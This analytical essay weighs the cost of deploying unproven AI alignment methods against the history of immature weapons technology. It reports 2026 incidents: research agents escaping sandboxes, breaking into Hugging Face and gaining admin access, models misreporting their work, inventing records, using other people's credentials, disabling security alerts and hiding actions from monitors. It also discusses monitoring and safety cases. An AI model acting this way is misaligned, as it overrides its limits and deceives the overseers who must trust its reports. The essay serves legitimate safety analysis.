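The July 2026 incident did more damage to outsiders but is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company trained several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found unapproved ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

In July OpenAI gave one of the models a difficult cybersecurity test, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. Agents that got stuck began to work together and look for answers outside the test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

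OpenAI's account separates several causes, only some of which concern alignment:

| Type of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating, and agents learned to communicate where they shouldn't |
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests |
| Containment | Agents combined previously unknown software flaws to get out of their sandboxes |
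| Test configuration | The tests lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products and included tasks that may have had no solution |
| Response | One team saw warning signs in late May, but the people handling a related problem in early July didn't know their significance |

Tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved seem to have mattered a lot. They made up 22 percent of the test (198 of 898 tasks) but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer.

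OpenAI had invested in ways to find and correct reward hacking, but these evidently didn't stop the model from learning to cheat. To that extent, an alignment method had failed. However, the company was relying mainly on the sandbox, rather than alignment, to keep the test safe, and it later concluded that isolation alone can't constrain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

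Some of OpenAI's alignment and monitoring methods might have worked if the company had used them. In a test OpenAI built afterward, using the public ChatGPT's setup and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Both claims rest on tests that OpenAI ran with hindsight. By then the company had improved its monitors' ability to catch this sort of behavior, so the monitors might have done less well in July. Still, a failure to switch on a monitor isn't evidence that monitoring is immature.

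OpenAI did not notice the unusual activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. The agents' first known internet access came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The pauses in training

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, moved staff to security and alignment work, and paused some of its training, including reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It said this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on August 26, more than five weeks after linking its agents to the break-in.

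A second pause followed after another research model used a configuration error on September 20 to get limited internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

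Most of the work during the September pause went into containment. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several new flaws. The 11 days are therefore a poor measure of the delay an immature alignment method causes. The delay was mostly due to a weak sandbox, though the company would have had less need for a strong one if its models had reliably stayed within their instructions.

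The two pauses covered different work, so adding them together doesn't give the delay to any one model. The wider effects are also hard to total. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. California sued the company the following month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and some of the incidents may not have involved an alignment method.

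### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in these tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorized without checking with them.

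Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, as OpenAI had wanted, but that this persistence is useful only if the model also stops for human input when it should. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had shown a much more dangerous form of the same problem.

The immediate consequence was a canceled release. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it didn't lose all the work. By early December the company had published safety reports for a successor, GPT-6.2. If those reports accompanied the release, as they usually do, customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI hasn't said how much the extra training cost.

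This is the closest AI equivalent to the torpedo ejection system that the Navy dropped from the Virginia-class submarine. OpenAI could still offer customers the earlier GPT-6 Astra, just as the Navy could use an older system. But nobody knows how GPT-6.1 would have behaved in public. News reports describe the tests only as internal, so it is unclear how closely they resembled real work.

GPT-6.2 did not clearly solve the problem. In his blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests have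 become less trustworthy. That seems too strong given Hsu and Arnesen's results, because a model that recognizes a test can also do worse on it, but the scores are harder to interpret.

### Tests closer to real work

OpenAI now tries to get around this by studying models in settings closer to actual use, for example by monitoring agents inside the company. In one case that a test designer might never have thought of, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

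The company also replays real conversations with new models and simulates the responses of any tools they use. This is still closer to TRL 6, because errors in the simulation can reveal that the work isn't real. For rarer problems, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user.

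None of this is a complete operational test. OpenAI points out that its researchers' work may not resemble that of other users, and that monitors can miss misbehavior. Safeguards that block a harmful action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. Weapons testers can fire a missile at an old ship to see whether the missile works, but AI developers can't safely test a model they don't yet trust by giving it full access to a bank or a hospital.

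The evidence still comes mostly from the developer, OpenAI, much as GAO's readiness ratings came from program offices. Outsiders have found problems that OpenAI missed. In October 2026 two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked the fixes.

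In November OpenAI gave METR and three other groups access to its internal models and records, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

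## Is the penalty for alignment methods comparable?

The penalty for relying on an unproven alignment method is probably similar in kind to the one for using immature technology in weapons, but harder to predict. When a method fails late, the developer has to redo work, as a weapons program does, though usually over weeks or months instead of years. But the failure can also hurt people outside the company, and GAO's measures of cost and schedule don't include that harm.

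### The case for a comparable penalty

GAO's explanation of overruns is not specific to weapons. An organization commits to a product before one of its components is proven, and people build their own work around that component. When the component fails, they have to redo that work with a deadline approaching. If AI development follows the same pattern, the penalty should be similar.

There is some evidence that a problem with one AI model can also delay unrelated work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its research clusters' use of frontier models for any work that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It reviewed jobs one by one before letting them resume, and in mid-August many were still waiting for more secure systems. According to Business Today's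 *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects to free people for security work. Many of these projects probably had little to do with the model that caused the trouble. Similarly, a failed sensor can idle engineers working on the rest of an aircraft.

Like weapons program managers, OpenAI was under pressure to stay on schedule. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. A company spokesman said OpenAI takes such reports seriously.

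The weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers depend on the unproven method. Most of the rework in 2026 went into sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. A contractor who knew a sensor was unproven and designed the aircraft to fly safely without it would face a much smaller penalty if the sensor failed.

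The argument therefore fits AI safeguards as a whole better than alignment training alone. That may change as agents get more access. An agent is useful largely because it can reach its user's files and accounts, so a sandbox that blocks this access would remove much of its value. For this reason, OpenAI says alignment becomes more important once people use a model for real work.

### Differences that change the size of the penalty

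Developers can often withdraw software in days. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but the Navy can't replace an aircraft carrier's launcher that quickly. Quick withdrawal greatly reduces the penalty for faults that people notice soon and that do little damage in the meantime. It helps less when the fault comes from training, because the developer still has to repair or retrain the model. Developers can't withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that define it) once they have published them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

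Harm to outsiders makes the penalty larger. GAO's figures cover what the Defense Department pays and how long it waits, so a similar accounting of the July incident would leave out Hugging Face's losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the incident's economic damage as minimal. However, he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is weak evidence of how likely such an event is. It is still reasonable to think the worst outcomes would cost far more than anything in a developer's own accounts.

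When a model can recognize tests, going ahead can be riskier than its scores suggest, but waiting is also less useful. A developer that spends six months repeating those tests may delay the release without reducing the risk.

Evidence about an alignment method may also not carry over to the next model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A monitoring method may therefore become less reliable even if nobody changes it.

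This increases the total delay from waiting, because the developer has to wait again for each major model, whereas a weapons program usually waits only once for a given technology. If a company that releases a new model every six months adds two months of testing to each, it will release three models in the time that four used to take.

Developers may also lack a proven method to fall back on. They can keep selling the previous model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But if they want the new model's abilities, they may find that the older alignment methods no longer work. The Army had the same problem with BAT's acoustic sensor.

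OpenAI's answer is to use several layers of protection, so that no single safeguard has to work every time. If three layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent get past all three. If one weakness makes all three miss the same actions, 10 percent still get through. In July, the agents escaped from their sandboxes during tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't covering, so the layers were much less independent than the 0.1 percent figure requires.

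### What developers can learn only from use

The best argument for going ahead early is that some failures appear only when people use a system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing systems gradually and correcting them as problems appear.

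OpenAI's experience gives this some support. It began letting outside developers use its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Researchers can't easily test for problems nobody has imagined.

A more recent case involved a model trained for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees with limited access to the model ran into failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It says models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in actual use. This suggests that OpenAI learned something general from the incidents.

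Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models couldn't yet act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Because current models do show these problems, he now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Defense Department similarly argues for accepting TRL 6 at Milestone B on the grounds that a TRL 7 test needs a prototype that may not exist yet.

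In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz objects that precautions can stop working when models change in important ways. A developer that responds only to harm it has already seen would then respond too late. This objection is serious for dangers that could do great damage the first time they appear, but weaker for a problem like sycophancy, which OpenAI could observe and reverse within days.

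But a developer can learn from use without releasing a model to everyone. The Navy learned about its periscope from one borrowed submarine, and OpenAI found the problems with its long-running model while only some employees were using it. The company now separates research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews resemble the Pentagon's milestones. They keep much of the benefit of gradual deployment while exposing fewer people to an unproven model.

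Small trials are still unlikely to reveal rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

### Adding expected harm to the break-even calculation

For weapons, an early start made sense if the months gained were worth more than the extra cost. AI needs another term for harm, including harm to outsiders. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size, and the relevant amount is how much of it waiting would remove. Going ahead early is then worthwhile if:

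*v* × *m* > *C* + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H*

Here *v* is the value of having the system a month sooner, *m* is the number of months gained, and *C* is the extra rework expected from an early start. The probability of serious harm is *p*₁ after an early start and *p*₂ after waiting for better evidence, and *H* is the size of that harm.

The table applies this to two invented cases: a chatbot update that the developer can withdraw, and an agent with broad network access that could do lasting damage. For the agent, the table sets *H* at the scale Amodei fears.

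| | Chatbot update | Agent with network access |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained | 1 | 6 |
| Value of each month | $20 million | $200 million |
| Extra rework | $2 million | $100 million |
| Chance of serious harm, early start | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of serious harm, after waiting | 2% | 0.2% |
| Size of the harm | $30 million | $200 billion |
| Benefit of starting early | $20 million | $1.2 billion |
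| Extra cost of starting early | $4.4 million | $1.7 billion |

The developer should release the chatbot update early, even if the rework and the harm were both doubled. The decision depends mainly on the value of releasing a month sooner, and waiting makes sense only if that value is below $4.4 million. Releasing a small personality change a month sooner may well be worth less than that, so a month of targeted tests could have been a good investment for an update like GPT-4o's.

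For the agent, waiting is better, but this depends heavily on how much the extra tests reduce the risk. The table assumes they cut it from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If they cut it only to 0.5 percent, the extra cost of starting early falls to $1.1 billion and the developer should not wait. Waiting is better only if the tests reduce the risk by more than 0.55 percentage points.

Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of serious harm is below 0.2 percent per release, a developer would need about 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 comparable releases without serious harm. The estimate has to come from indirect evidence and judgment, and reasonable people could easily disagree by enough to change the conclusion.

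Whether a developer gains by waiting also depends on how much of the harm it expects to bear. At 10 percent, its own extra cost from an early start would be $260 million, well below the $1.2 billion benefit. Waiting would be in its interest only if it expected to bear at least about 69 percent. Weapons program offices have a similar incentive to start early.

Some possible harms, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, can't be sensibly quantified. The formula then helps little, because the answer depends on whatever number someone chooses for *H*. It would probably be better to agree on the highest acceptable probability of such a harm and ask whether the evidence is good enough to show that the actual probability is lower.

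### Who decides whether the evidence is good enough

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, rather than requiring evidence only before release. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

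The newer part of this is that a training run would need an approved argument before it could continue. Altman presented it as a bigger change from older safety frameworks, which he said focused on the deployment of finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically called for evaluations during training too.

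*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn) describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all training that relies on the case if someone later finds a problem that could undermine it.

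Amodei's September proposal gives outsiders a larger role. Independent evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like" access to a company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

The Pentagon's former certification is a useful standard of comparison:

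| | Pentagon certification, 2009 to 2024 | OpenAI's training guidelines | Amodei's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A senior official, using a technical review from outside the program | Senior company leaders, after a colleague's dissent | Outside evaluators report, but the company decides |
| Standard for the evidence | A demonstration in a relevant environment | A written argument about three kinds of safeguard | The company's own safety practices and commitments |
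| Who can make an exception | The same official, on national security grounds | The company, which can revise its guidelines | The company, which can revise its commitments |
| Who learns of an exception | Congress, in writing | A board committee can see the safety case | The evaluators, if they have enough access |

OpenAI's guidelines give several people a veto, but all of them work for the company. Embedded evaluators are independent but have no veto. The Pentagon's system wasn't fully independent either, because the official belonged to the department that wanted the weapon. Its main advantages were a minimum standard set in law and a written explanation to Congress whenever an official waived it.

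The evaluators' access is limited in practice. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes some information, such as the designs of its models. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot project. Companies have an understandable reason to protect their designs, but a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor it.

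Anthropic's policy illustrates the problem with exceptions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This works like a waiver the company granted itself in advance, on competitive grounds.

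According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic delayed a model anyway nine months later, moving the start of its main training from November to January to improve security and alignment. It said it might wait longer. A developer can therefore choose to wait without a binding rule, but outsiders can't count on it to make the same choice when a competitor is closer.

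Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of development. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, explains that the tests and audits could block an unsafe model. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

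According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated earlier was meant to let the Commerce Department, with support from an independent evaluator, ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. That would move the decision outside the company, which neither the safety cases nor the embedded evaluators do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports required assessments but asks who would audit them and judge whether they are adequate. He suspects that a determined company could satisfy the wording of almost any reporting rule. The Defense Department's readiness reviews had a similar weakness, since program managers supplied the evidence.

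OpenAI's latest proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model crosses a capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would help determine when a developer needs more evidence, much as the cost threshold determines which weapons count as major defense acquisition programs.

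A model could become more capable without crossing a threshold like this, just as an expensive weapon can avoid the Milestone B rules by taking the middle tier route. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores OpenAI has published.

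### Readiness levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) proposes a version of TRLs for machine learning. Its scale runs from 0, for first principles, to 9, for deployment, with a review at each level. A project can move back down the scale when a review or a problem in use shows that it needs more work. This would suit alignment methods, because their earlier results may not hold for a new model.

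The scale is meant for machine learning systems in general, so it would need changes before anyone could use it to rate alignment methods. For example, a level number alone would leave out most of what a safety reviewer needs to know, so a rating would also have to include which model the developer tested, what access the model had and how often it seemed to recognize the test.

Lavin and colleagues support their framework with case studies, which can show that the framework is usable but don't show that systems with higher scores fail less often. To find out, researchers would have to compare the scores with later results, as Katz and colleagues did for weapons. Even for weapons, after years of GAO data, the link between technology maturity and costs was uncertain, so it would be unwise to assume that a similar scale works for AI.

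### How to measure the penalty

Developers have published a lot about their delays, but it is hard to measure the penalty from what they have released. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work without saying which projects they had left. Neither company has published a fixed baseline like the ones GAO uses.

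The reasons for a delay also matter. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said its six-week delay had nothing to do with any security incident. If so, it counts as time lost to waiting for better evidence. OpenAI's pause after the July break-in resulted mostly from going ahead with inadequate safeguards. Adding the two together would mix time lost to the precaution with time lost to the problem it is meant to prevent.

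A useful study would follow every major model from the start of training, including models that the developer never released. For each one, the developer would record the following before training or release, and an outside group could hold the records so that nobody could revise them later:

- the planned release date, computing budget and staff time
- the alignment methods the developer was relying on, and what else it had in place if they failed
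- the most realistic test of each method, and how often the model appeared to recognize it

Researchers would then count delays, repairs, withdrawals and incidents over a fixed period, such as the first year after release. They would have to include harm to outsiders and separate failures of alignment from failures of containment. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to collect these data because their role already includes reporting incidents.

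The number of models is a problem. Suppose 20 percent of models released with immature methods have a serious incident, compared with 10 percent of those released with mature ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need this many models in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

Collecting almost 400 major models could take many years, and the early ones would be weak evidence about the later ones. As with weapons, comparing within each program may be more practical. A single model can have well-tested safeguards against one kind of misbehavior and poorly tested ones against another, such as sycophancy in GPT-4o's case. If researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of 20 models, they would have 400 comparisons, though not fully independent ones.

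Such a study could still mislead. Developers probably test most carefully for the problems they already expect, which could make testing look harmful. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so a careful company could appear to have a worse record than a careless one. Researchers could reduce the second problem by using the same monitoring and definition of an incident for every model, but competing developers would have to agree on both.
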